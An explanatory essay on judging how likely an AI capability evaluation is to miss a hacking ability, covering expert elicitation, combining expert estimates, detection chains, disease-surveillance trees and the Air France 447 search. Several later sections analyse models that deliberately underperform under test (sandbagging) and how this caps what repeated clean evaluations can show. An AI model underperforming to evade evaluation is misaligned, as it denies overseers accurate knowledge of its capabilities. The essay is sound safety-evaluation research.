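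The testers who designed the campaign know it best, but they may take the question as a challenge to their competence. Renooij recommends explaining that the facilitator wants an honest assessment, not a promise. That won't help much when an expert's bonus depends on the model's release, so at least some of the experts should come from outside the company.

Everyone then receives the same dossier, which here would contain the campaign's own records and the results of comparable evaluations. O'Hagan uses dossiers to counter availability, the tendency to judge by whatever comes easily to mind. Without one, an expert might think only of a memorable case such as Project Naptime.

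The experts then train on questions whose answers the facilitator can look up, which shows them whether their probabilities tend to be too extreme. This is hard to do by correspondence. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote procedure, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, but O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read or not understood them.

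Before giving a number, each expert lists reasons on both sides. The campaign might find the ability because the testers have two weeks and because most capable models would write an exploit when asked. It might miss the ability because the testers start with weak tools, because the graders read the exploits without running them, or because the model holds back. An expert who lists only the first kind of reason will probably be too confident. The facilitator keeps both lists. *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Meyer and Booker, 1990), a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats experts' reasoning as data, along with their answers.

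The facilitator also avoids suggesting a number, because people tend to stay close to any figure they have just considered, an effect called anchoring. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people who took his courses. Half first judged the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, then the probability that there were more than 2 million. The other half answered in the reverse order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities for both.

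The expert therefore starts by choosing the extremes. The facilitator might ask the expert to imagine 100 models that have the ability, each going through this same campaign, and to give the smallest and largest numbers of them that the campaign could plausibly catch. If the expert says 55 and 97, the facilitator then asks the expert to imagine hearing that the true number was 50. If the expert could believe it, the range is too narrow. The expert gives a single figure, say 90, only after this check.

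According to Renooij, people find it easier to count imaginary cases than to handle percentages, and some evidence suggests that counting reduces several biases. But two cancer specialists in one project often could not imagine 100 patients with the same features of a rare tumour. An evaluator who has seen only a few capable models may have the same difficulty, and could instead say how likely the campaign is to succeed.

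The facilitator then checks that the answers are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The expert says how many of the 100 models the campaign would miss, which should be 10, given the earlier answer that it would detect the ability in 90. The expert also judges how often the ability would take each form and how often the campaign would miss each form. Suppose these judgements match the earlier table of forms, which gave a miss probability of 20%. The expert then has to change either the 90 or one of the judgements about the forms. Perhaps the expert had been thinking only of models that show the ability readily, and on reflection lowers the 90 to 80.

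The facilitator can also check that the expert's detection probability falls if the testers have one week instead of two, and rises if they start with better tools. Renooij reports that when one of Edwards's experts paid attention to such relationships, the expert gave nearly the same answers when asked again. None of these checks shows that the 80% is right, since an expert can be consistently wrong, but they catch answers that the expert would not defend. Renooij suggests limiting sessions to an hour, because they tire the expert more than the facilitator.

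### Ways of asking, and very small probabilities

Some experts dislike stating numbers but will readily make choices. With them, the facilitator can use a probability wheel, which is a disc with two coloured sections and a spinner. The facilitator asks which is more likely, the spinner landing on red or the campaign reporting the ability if the model has it, and adjusts the size of the red section until the expert can't choose. If red then covers 80% of the disc, the expert's detection probability is 80%.

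A lottery with known odds works the same way. Both options should offer the same prize, because an expert's choice between a gamble and a sure sum of money also depends on their attitude to risk. Renooij finds that lotteries take a long time to learn and can be distasteful, as when a doctor has to imagine winning a holiday if a patient dies.

Wheels and printed scales stop working when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A miss probability of 0.1% makes a clean result ten times as strong as one of 1%, but the difference is almost invisible on a wheel or a 10 cm line:

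| Miss probability | Section of the wheel | Distance from the end of the line | Odds of detection | Chance of the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72° | 20 mm | 4 to 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 18° | 5 mm | 19 to 1 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.6° | 1 mm | 99 to 1 | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.36° | 0.1 mm | 999 to 1 | 0.026% |

Another scale, described by Renooij, puts words beside the numbers, from "impossible" at 0% through "improbable" at 15% and "uncertain" at 25% up to "certain" at 100%. It is quick to use, which matters to someone who needs hundreds of probabilities. But it has no mark between 0% and 15%, where a good evaluation's miss probability would lie, and people who use scales tend to choose values towards the middle.

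A logarithmic scale of odds avoids the crowding because equal distances multiply the odds by the same factor, so odds of 9:1, 99:1 and 999:1 lie almost equally far apart. Renooij suggests using odds or their logarithms for rare events, but notes that people naturally picture probability on an evenly spaced scale. A logarithmic scale can also make extreme odds too easy to give. Moving a mark from 99:1 to 999:1 looks like a small step, but hardly any evaluator has the experience to support saying that the campaign would miss only one capable model in a thousand.

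The mathematician Bruno de Finetti expressed conditional probabilities as bets that both sides call off if the condition fails. Here, the expert would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the evaluation reports the ability, with a full refund if the model turns out to lack it. In the invented example, the fair price is 80 cents. Of 1,000 tickets bought at that price, 800 are refunded, and the other 200 cost $160 in total and pay out $160. The prior doesn't affect the price, so the price depends only on the quality of the test. But for a very good test, 99 cents and 99.9 cents differ by less than a cent, so the expert has little reason to think hard about which is right. Settling a real bet would also require finding out whether the model had the ability, so the expert usually has to imagine the bet.

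An interval question asks the expert for a range that has, say, a 90% probability of containing the number of capable models caught out of 100. O'Hagan doubts that people can judge such limits. In a small experiment, he asked people for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or "almost sure" of. He prefers quartiles, which require the expert only to divide the range into equally likely parts.

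Intervals cause a further problem near the ends of the scale. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say that experts judging a very high percentage may give 100% as the figure that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding, even though it can't exceed 100%. Analysts sometimes subtract a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, so that the software will run, but this doesn't improve the judgement.

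A range also has to be reduced to a single probability before it can be used in Bayes' rule. That probability is the average of the possibilities, which may differ from the median. Suppose the expert thinks the campaign is equally likely to miss 5, 10, 20 or 45 of every 100 capable models. The median is 15, but the average is 20, so the miss probability is 20%. Using 15% would lower the probability that the model has the ability, after a clean result, from 5% to 3.8%.

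### Three ways to handle disagreement

Suppose one expert gives a miss probability of 5% and another gives 40%, but they agree on the 20% prior and the 5% false-alarm probability. After a clean result, the first would put the chance that the model has the ability at 1.3%, and the second would put it at 9.5%. Three established protocols would handle this disagreement differently.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which O'Hagan helped to develop, experts discuss the gap between their judgements. They first write down their judgements privately, then the facilitator reveals them and asks for explanations. The discussion might show that the first expert assumed the testers would get better tools on the second day. If the test plan includes no such tools, that expert can correct the mistake instead of settling on a number in between.

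The group then agrees on a single distribution to describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their judgements and hearing the discussion. It need not match what any member believes. O'Hagan says his groups have always managed to agree on a distribution.

Groups can also agree for bad reasons, such as deference to a dominant member. In a 2014 session on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over, O'Hagan's group gave a 20% probability to the rate rising by more than 4%, although four of the five experts had individually given at least 25%. O'Hagan says he questioned this and the experts had their reasons, but the written record omits the exchange. He concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

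In IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator and estimate again, and a formula combines the final answers. If the two experts moved to 10% and 30%, a plain average would be 20%. The experts do not have to agree, which protects a lone dissenter who turns out to be right. O'Hagan objects to all such formulas because the result is nobody's belief, so it is unclear what it means as a subjective probability.

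The classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their field. The analyst already knows the answers or soon will. If the first expert earned 80% of the weight, the combined miss probability would be 12%, and the chance that the AI has the ability after a clean result would be 3.1%.

O'Hagan argues that nobody can say which protocol is most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many genuine experts to different protocols and test them on questions whose answers later became known. Nobody has done this on an adequate scale.

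### Cooke's two scores

The classical model usually asks for three figures about each unknown quantity: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). After M test questions, the analyst calculates the share of true answers, s₁ to s₄, that fell in each interval. The first score, called statistical accuracy or calibration, starts from

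2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The total is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities, and grows as they move further apart. The score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would get a total at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With ten questions, the best possible split of the true answers is one, four, four and one, which scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges were too narrow, so that three true answers fell below them and three above, would score 0.002.

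The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. It uses a similar formula to compare the expert's distribution with an even spread over all plausible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, while one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions.

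Statistical accuracy dominates the weights because it varies far more than information does, and this can make the weights sensitive to accidents. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that four of the first expert's middle estimates are exactly right. The formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval, so the first expert scores 0.39 for statistical accuracy and the second scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against giving such differences much importance when both scores are well above 0.05.

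But large differences are common. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. Someone recruiting experts to judge an evaluation should therefore not assume that people who know about hacking are also good at estimating probabilities.

### Do performance weights beat equal ones?

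There is a stronger case for testing experts than for weighting them by their results. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the same 33 studies when the weights were set and tested on the same questions. For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then won in 26 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if neither method were better.

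That comparison multiplies the scores for statistical accuracy and information, and each combination did better on one of them. On questions that had not set the weights, the performance-weighted combination had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equal-weighted one, but twice the information. It scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower, though they were somewhat less reliable. Given Hanea and Nane's warning about small differences, the loss of accuracy may not matter much. Still, a developer who fears overconfidence about a clean result might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of the equal-weighted combination.

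Earlier researchers disagreed about whether performance weights had any advantage. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that the approach is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the analyst then tests them on that question.

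Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, also found that many of Lin and Cheng's figures did not match the published ones, and could not identify six of their 28 studies. These criticisms are serious, but Cooke invented the model. O'Hagan points out that all these tests measure only how well the weights predict answers to other test questions, not how well they predict the unknown quantities that the experts were hired to judge.

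The classical model is also awkward to apply to a detection probability. Its usual form deals with quantities that vary continuously, such as costs or rates. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for such quantities, and say that scoring the probabilities of single events reliably takes many more. A developer could instead ask experts how many of 100 capable models the campaign would catch, and use test questions with the same format. The experts would then give ranges for a rate, and the difficulties near 100% described above would apply.

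### Averaging 5% and 40%

Without test questions, the developer still has to combine the two experts' figures. The obvious choices give different answers:

- The arithmetic mean of 5% and 40% is 22.5%. A clean result then leaves a 5.6% chance that the model has the ability.
- The geometric mean, the square root of 0.05 × 0.40, is 14.1%. A clean result then leaves a 3.6% chance.

The arithmetic mean is right if the experts hold different accounts of the campaign and each account is equally likely to be correct. For example, the first expert may think that the testers chose the right tools, and the second that they chose the wrong ones. The miss probability is then half of 5% plus half of 40%, by the same rule used to average over the forms of the ability.

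The geometric mean suits a different kind of disagreement, in which the experts share one account of the campaign but judge the strength of the evidence imprecisely. If they are as likely to double that strength as to halve it, their errors are multiplicative and tend to cancel in the geometric mean, because it averages logarithms.

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives 3.6% whether the developer combines their figures before or after updating on the result. With arithmetic averaging, the order matters. Averaging the experts' final probabilities, 1.3% and 9.5%, gives 5.4%, while averaging before updating gives 5.6%. The difference arises because the second expert's figures made a clean result more probable (84%, compared with 77% for the first), so the result is slight evidence that the second expert is right. Averaging the final probabilities leaves this evidence out. Colson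 and Cooke note that supporters of geometric averaging value a closely related property, which they call being "externally Bayesian".

But the 14.1% is not quite a miss probability, because the geometric mean of the two detection probabilities, 95% and 60%, is 75.5%, and the two means add up to only 89.6%. To make them add up to 100%, the developer has to rescale the miss probability to 15.8%, and a clean result then leaves a 4.0% chance that the model has the ability.

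The geometric mean also gives a very confident expert a lot of influence. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would leave a 5.0% chance of the ability, hardly less than before, while the geometric mean would leave 0.17%. Few people could justify a miss probability of 0.01% for an adaptive campaign, so the arithmetic mean is the safer default for a clean result when nobody can find out why the experts disagree. O'Hagan cites a 1985 review by Simon French, which proposed two reasonable consistency requirements and reported that no fixed rule for combining probabilities, including the arithmetic mean, can meet both.

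If the experts give ranges, averaging the ends of the ranges is even worse. Suppose the first expert's range is 2 to 10 misses in 100, with a best guess of 5, and the second's is 30 to 60, with a best guess of 40. Averaging the ends gives 16 to 35, which excludes both best guesses. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, and in 18 of them this kind of averaging was so overconfident that a statistical test at the 5% level would reject its accuracy. Averaging the distributions avoids this, because it keeps the possibilities that each expert considered likely.

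### Scoring judgements when nobody learns the truth

People who judge evaluations often can't check their probabilities against outcomes, as weather forecasters can, because nobody learns whether the model had the ability. In the invented example of 1,000 models, the 40 capable models that the evaluation misses look exactly like the 760 that lack the ability and get a clean result.

Scoring only the confirmed cases would make the problem worse. If the developer investigates every report and confirms the ability in the other 160 capable models, the evaluation will have caught every model known to be capable. An expert who said 100% would then get the best score, while one who correctly said 80% would look too cautious. Discoveries after release would correct some of this error, but only for abilities that users find and disclose.

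One substitute is to test the experts on related questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will become known shortly after the session. If none are available, they accept questions about past results that the experts don't know, or about future results from a neighbouring field. For an evaluation of hacking ability, the facilitator might ask how many tasks in an upcoming benchmark the model will solve after another week of capability elicitation, or how many planted flaws a team of human testers will find in an unfamiliar program. The questions should also have the same format as the real one, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another.

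These questions can show whether an expert is generally overconfident and whether they understand the tools and testers. They are less likely to cover the most troubling cases, such as models that hide the ability, which account for 8 of the 20 percentage points of miss probability in the table of forms. An expert could do very well on questions about benchmarks and planted flaws, and so receive most of the weight, while knowing nothing about how often a capable model would hide its ability.

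The other substitute scores experts against each other. In Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a multiple-choice question and predict how others will answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the rest rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose that a panel judges whether the campaign would catch at least 80 of 100 capable models. Everyone predicts that 25% of the members will say no, but 40% do. Members who say no score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who say yes score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. An honest answer therefore has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

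*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. But his argument depends on having many respondents who start from the same beliefs, and a panel of five specialists is far from meeting that condition. The method also rewards honesty, but an honest expert may still be wrong about the test.

Karger and colleagues propose a simpler method. They divide forecasters with good track records into two teams and reward each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer well, each forecaster's best strategy is to work out the truth. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for other questions that are hard to score in the usual way, such as long-range scenarios.

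The evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but limited. In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the truth, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, skilled forecasters ranked 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, but their accuracy could not be measured because the true answer is not observable. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

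Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could also score well by agreeing on a lazy answer. If three people all expect each other to pick the same round number, each will score best by picking it. The remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious.

Private information is harder to deal with on a small panel. A tester who knows that the graders never ran the exploits should raise the miss probability, but will lose points for doing so if the other team doesn't know this. Karger and colleagues would use large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding out, the chance that none of them does is only 0.5%. With four opponents, it is 66%. Few evaluations have 100 people who know them well enough to judge, so the method would often lower the tester's score for using the most valuable information anyone on the panel has.

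Reciprocal scoring also cannot correct an error that both teams share. Suppose everyone wrongly believes that no capable model would hide its ability. If they drop that form from the table and rescale the other weights, they will all give a miss probability of 13% instead of 20%, and each will get full marks.

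## Breaking detection into steps, and tests that fail together

An expert who gives a detection probability in one go has to weigh the tasks, the testers and the graders all at once. The facilitator can ask about each of them separately and multiply the answers. In the invented example, the campaign reports the ability only if three things happen:

- The tasks cover the route by which the ability would appear. They might all concern web servers, for instance, when the model's skill is with phone software. The experts give this step a probability of 0.95.
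- Supposing that the tasks cover the route, capability elicitation brings the ability out. The experts give this 0.90.
- Supposing that the model writes a working exploit, the scorer recognises it. The experts give this 0.94.

detection probability = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.80

The multiplication is exact only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. A scorer who recognises 94% of exploits in general may do worse on the ones that this campaign would draw out, if those are unusual. Of 1,000 models with the ability, the campaign would lose these at each step:

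| Step | Models reaching it | Models lost there | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover the route | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Capability elicitation brings the ability out | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| Scorer recognises it | 855 | 51 | 804 |

With detection broken into steps, different people can answer the questions they know most about, and the developer can see where improvements would help. A perfect scorer would raise the detection probability to 86%, and perfect capability elicitation would raise it to 89%. Even perfecting both could not raise it above 95%, because 5% of capable models have an ability that the tasks don't test.

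Small errors at each step add up. If the experts overestimate the probability of every step by 5 percentage points, the true detection probability is 68%, and the chance that the model has the ability after a clean result is 7.7% instead of 5%. Leaving out a step is equivalent to giving it a probability of 1. This chain omits the step from the grader's finding to the final report. The evaluation reports the ability only if the final report lists the exploit, and the report might leave out an exploit the grader found.

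Leaving out a route to detection, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Suppose that when the tasks don't cover the ability, testers still find it by chance 20% of the time. This adds 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.94, or about 1 percentage point, to the detection probability. A full account therefore needs a tree with several branches, like those vets have drawn for years.

### Scenario trees for animal disease

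A country that wants to export sheep may have to argue that its flocks don't have a disease, using records that show no cases. Testing every animal is impractical and the tests are imperfect, so the argument has to be about probability. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, the European Union replaced the category "free" with "negligible risk" for classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, because freedom from the disease is so hard to demonstrate.

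*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) sets out a way to calculate the probability that a country's surveillance would detect a disease if it were present. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the current reference method. The analyst draws a tree for each kind of surveillance. Some branch points divide the animals into groups with different risks, one separates infected from uninfected animals, and the rest are steps towards detection, such as a farmer noticing symptoms or a laboratory test coming back positive. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in detection, then adds the results.

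The analyst also has to say how common the disease would be if it were present, a figure called the design prevalence. If it is p, and the surveillance would detect any one infected flock with probability d, then the chance of at least one detection among n flocks is

1 − (1 − p × d)^n

Vets call this the sensitivity of the surveillance, and it serves as the detection probability. They usually set the false-alarm probability to zero because they follow up every positive test until they have confirmed or refuted it. A developer could do much the same by rerunning every exploit that a grader accepts.

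Where no data exist for a step, someone judges it. Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, built a tree for *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that makes sheep and goats abort. Switzerland had its last reported case in 1985 and relies partly on farmers to report abortions. In the model, once an infected flock has had more than one abortion, three more steps lead to detection:

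| Step | Switzerland | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer calls a vet | 20% | 50% |
| Vet takes a sample | 50% | 65% |
| Laboratory test is positive | 95% | 95% |
| All three | 9.5% | 31% |

The Swiss figures for farmers and vets come from Hadorn's personal experience. Farmers and vets in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common, were presumably more alert to it. The laboratory test is equally good in both columns, so the threefold difference comes entirely from how people behave.

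The tree also showed that farmers' reports could not detect infection in small flocks, however much these steps improved. Hadorn and colleagues assumed that a farmer would ignore a single abortion, and that an infected flock of fewer than 20 animals would contain only one infected animal. Such a flock could never have a second abortion, so its detection probability was zero. 80.8% of Swiss flocks were that small, and even many years without a report would have given no information about them. Switzerland also tests a random sample of flocks every year, which can include these small flocks.

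In the model, an infected Swiss flock has about a 0.7% chance of being detected in a year, averaged over all flock sizes. With a design prevalence of 0.2%, about 46 of the country's 23,236 flocks would be infected, and the formula gives a 29% chance of finding at least one. But the formula treats the flocks as independent, and farmers who have not seen the disease for decades may all be equally unaware of it. Suppose the 20% meant a 20% chance that every farmer would call a vet and an 80% chance that none would. Each flock's average chance of detection would stay the same, but the chance of finding at least one infected flock would drop to about 16%. Martin, Cameron and Greiner include ways to allow for such dependence, both within one kind of surveillance and between kinds.

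Surveillance records can't show whether experts judged the probabilities of the steps correctly. Meletis and colleagues point out that experts may give detection probabilities that fit a different definition of infection from the analyst's, and that nobody could detect the mismatch. Even in the worst case, where the disease arrives and surveillance misses it, the miss is compatible with any detection probability below 100%. Similarly, a developer that put its chance of detecting an ability at 80% could say that missing the ability was compatible with that figure.

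### Checking a product of steps against the truth

Researchers have checked a related calculation for AI agents, which are models with software that lets them act over many steps. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how often an agent would complete a dangerous task when success is very rare. They divided the task into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the start of each, and combined the success rates. With four milestones and a 10% success rate at each, the product is one in 10,000, which would take a huge number of complete runs to measure directly.

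Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to count successes directly. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems, and most of the agents used GPT-4o. The team ran each task 100 times from start to finish and took 100 samples at each milestone.

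How well the estimates matched direct measurement depended on what the team counted as success. When a run had to pass every milestone in order, the directly measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When a correct final answer was enough, it fell outside for seven, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the rate because the product counts only one route to the answer and agents can take others. The team had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the error may well be larger for open-ended work such as debugging a large program. Milestone estimates also vary less between repetitions than direct counts do, which could make a wrong figure look precise.

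A second method, which uses expert help, did worse. The agent offers several possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns to them, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is only 1/2 even when the agent's first choice is good, so an agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low for every task and correlated only weakly with the actual rates.

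The models in these experiments are now old, but the faults come from the arithmetic and would remain with newer models. The faults have a different effect on a chain of detection steps. Overlooking a route to a dangerous ability makes the ability look rarer than it is, which is falsely reassuring, whereas overlooking a route to detection makes the evaluation look weaker than it is and only makes the developer more cautious. A detection chain is falsely reassuring when experts overlook a step or judge one too generously.

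In the preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed one of Phuong and colleagues' published results to work out what failing every run at the milestones implies about an agent that keeps trying. Two Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. A model with an 8.8% success rate at every milestone would have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty times, so at 97.5% confidence the data do not exclude a rate that high.

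If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all four milestones in a row, and its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes need not be consecutive, and the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route, an assumption that failed in the 2024 experiments. They also assume that the agent's success rates in use, whatever has happened so far, are no higher than those measured from prepared states.

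Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which that last assumption fails. Suppose an agent succeeds at everything when some hidden condition holds and fails at everything otherwise. The condition holds in 10% of cases and lasts for the whole series of attempts. Testing two milestones separately, each from a fresh start, would show a 10% success rate at each, and multiplying those rates would give a 1% chance of passing both. But an agent that passes one milestone always passes the other, so the true chance of passing both is 10%. Misses can depend on a shared hidden condition in the same way.

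### Campaigns that share a reason to miss

The chain shows which parts of a campaign are new each time the developer repeats it. Suppose three campaigns use new testers and new scorers but the same tasks. The 5% of capable models whose ability lies outside those tasks will pass all three. The other 95% each have a 15% chance of passing any one campaign, and so a 0.4% chance of passing all three. Altogether, 5.3% of capable models would pass all three, compared with 0.8% if the misses were independent. Three passes would leave a 1.5% chance that the model has the ability, instead of 0.2%.

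The shared tasks are a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several tests miss together. Writing new tasks would remove it. A common cause within the model itself is harder to remove, and deliberate underperformance is the obvious candidate. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised agent that wants to do dangerous things and knows that its evaluators will withdraw it if its total score for danger gets too high. Under certain conditions, its best strategy is to score lower than it could. The more it stands to gain after release, the more willing it is to hold back. Bringing in a new team does not remove that incentive. The analysis does not estimate how often real models behave this way, so the developer needs expert judgement for that.

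The 0.90 for capability elicitation was a judgement about a model that does its best. Suppose the experts now add that, in 15% of cases where the ability exists, the model underperforms under test, and that each campaign then detects the ability only 10% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the detection probability is 80%, as before. The probability that a capable model passes one campaign is

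0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.305

instead of 0.20. Dividing by 0.95 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.32, and a clean result leaves a 7.4% chance that the model has the ability.

One campaign therefore loses some of its value, but repetition loses much more. The probability that a capable model passes three campaigns is

0.15 × 0.90³ + 0.85 × 0.20³ = 0.116

and nearly all of it comes from models that underperform. Three clean campaigns leave a 3.3% chance of the ability, against 0.2% if each campaign had an independent 20% chance of missing it. The lower average detection probability explains little of the gap. It is now 69.5%, and three independent campaigns with that figure would leave 0.8%.

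If the model has the ability despite three clean campaigns, there is a 94% chance that it is underperforming. A fourth campaign of the same kind would then detect the ability only 14% of the time, and another clean result would lower the probability that the model has the ability only from 3.3% to 3.0%. Getting below 1% would take 25 clean campaigns.

### The floor

Now suppose that the campaigns never detect anything when the model underperforms, and that they never give a false alarm. More testing can rule out the capable models that do their best, but not the ones that underperform. In general, let s be the share of capable models that no campaign can detect, and m the miss probability for the rest. The probability that a capable model passes n campaigns is

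s + (1 − s) × m^n

As n grows, the second term vanishes and s remains. A model without the ability always passes, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below s, and

lowest possible posterior odds = prior odds × s

In the example this gives odds of 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, or a probability of 3.6%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models, 200 have the ability, and 30 of those pass however long testing continues. The 800 that lack the ability also always pass, so 30 of the 830 models that always pass have it.

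| Clean campaigns | Misses independent | Underperforming models detected 10% of the time | Underperforming models never detected, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

The floor is almost proportional to s. If the experts had said 5% instead of 15%, the floor would be 1.2%, and if they had said 30%, it would be 7.0%. A developer that has run many campaigns therefore depends heavily on the experts' estimate of s, which it cannot check with those campaigns.

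False alarms make clean results slightly less reassuring. With the original 5% false-alarm probability, independent from one campaign to the next, the chance of the ability falls to a minimum of 4.4% after three clean campaigns and is back up to 5.9% after ten. By then, about 40% of the models without the ability would have set off at least one false alarm, while models whose ability is undetectable would still have a perfect record. Each further clean result after the third therefore slightly raises the chance of the ability. This calculation is limited by its assumption that false alarms are independent, since they can also have a common cause, such as one lenient grader.

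Working on the common cause is usually more useful than repeating the test. If the developer found a way to halve the 15%, three clean campaigns would leave a 1.8% chance of the ability. Without that improvement, reaching 1.8% would take 14 clean campaigns. A test with a different weakness also helps. Suppose another test detects the ability only half the time, whether or not the model underperforms, and has a 5% false-alarm probability. After three clean campaigns, a clean result on this test would lower the chance from 3.3% to 1.8%, while a fourth clean campaign would lower it only to 3.0%.

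### The search for Air France 447

In the search for Air France Flight 447, analysts had to judge how much evidence a silent search gave about the wreck's location, and the wreck was later found. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that it had to lie within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit sound in water. Two ships listened for 31 days, until the beacons' batteries were due to run out, and heard nothing. Sonar searches of the sea floor in 2009 and 2010 also found nothing.

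In July 2010 the investigators asked a team of search analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the work. The analysts represented the possible locations by 75,000 points and multiplied the probability of each by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there. They noted that they had to use subjective probabilities because nobody could repeat the crash 1,000 times to see where the plane landed.

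The very first search needed a correction for an unknown common cause. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. The analysts worked out the chance of missing the debris on each leg of each flight, using US Coast Guard tables, and multiplied these chances as if they were independent. On that basis a failure lasting almost six days seemed too unlikely. They decided that there was a 70% chance that the search had been useless for reasons they didn't know, and set the miss probability to

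0.7 + 0.3 × (the product from the tables)

This has the same form as the formula for the floor. The miss probability at a spot could not fall below 70%, however many flights had passed over it.

For the acoustic search, the analysts broke detection into two steps. At least one beacon had to survive the crash, and the ships had to hear a working beacon when they passed within 1,730 metres of it. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a single beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. A calculation gave the ships at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within that range, but the analysts capped the figure at 90% because past searches had shown that estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic.

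What remained was whether the two beacons would fail separately or together:

| Assumption | Both beacons dead | Search detects at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The beacons fail independently | 4% | 92% |
| They survive or fail together | 20% | 72% |
| Weighted average, 25% and 75% | 16% | 77% |

The analysts chose the weights by judgement, giving more to joint failure because the recorders might have been mounted close together. They arrived at a 23% probability that the acoustic search would miss a wreck within range. By their figures, dead beacons accounted for 16 of those 23 percentage points.

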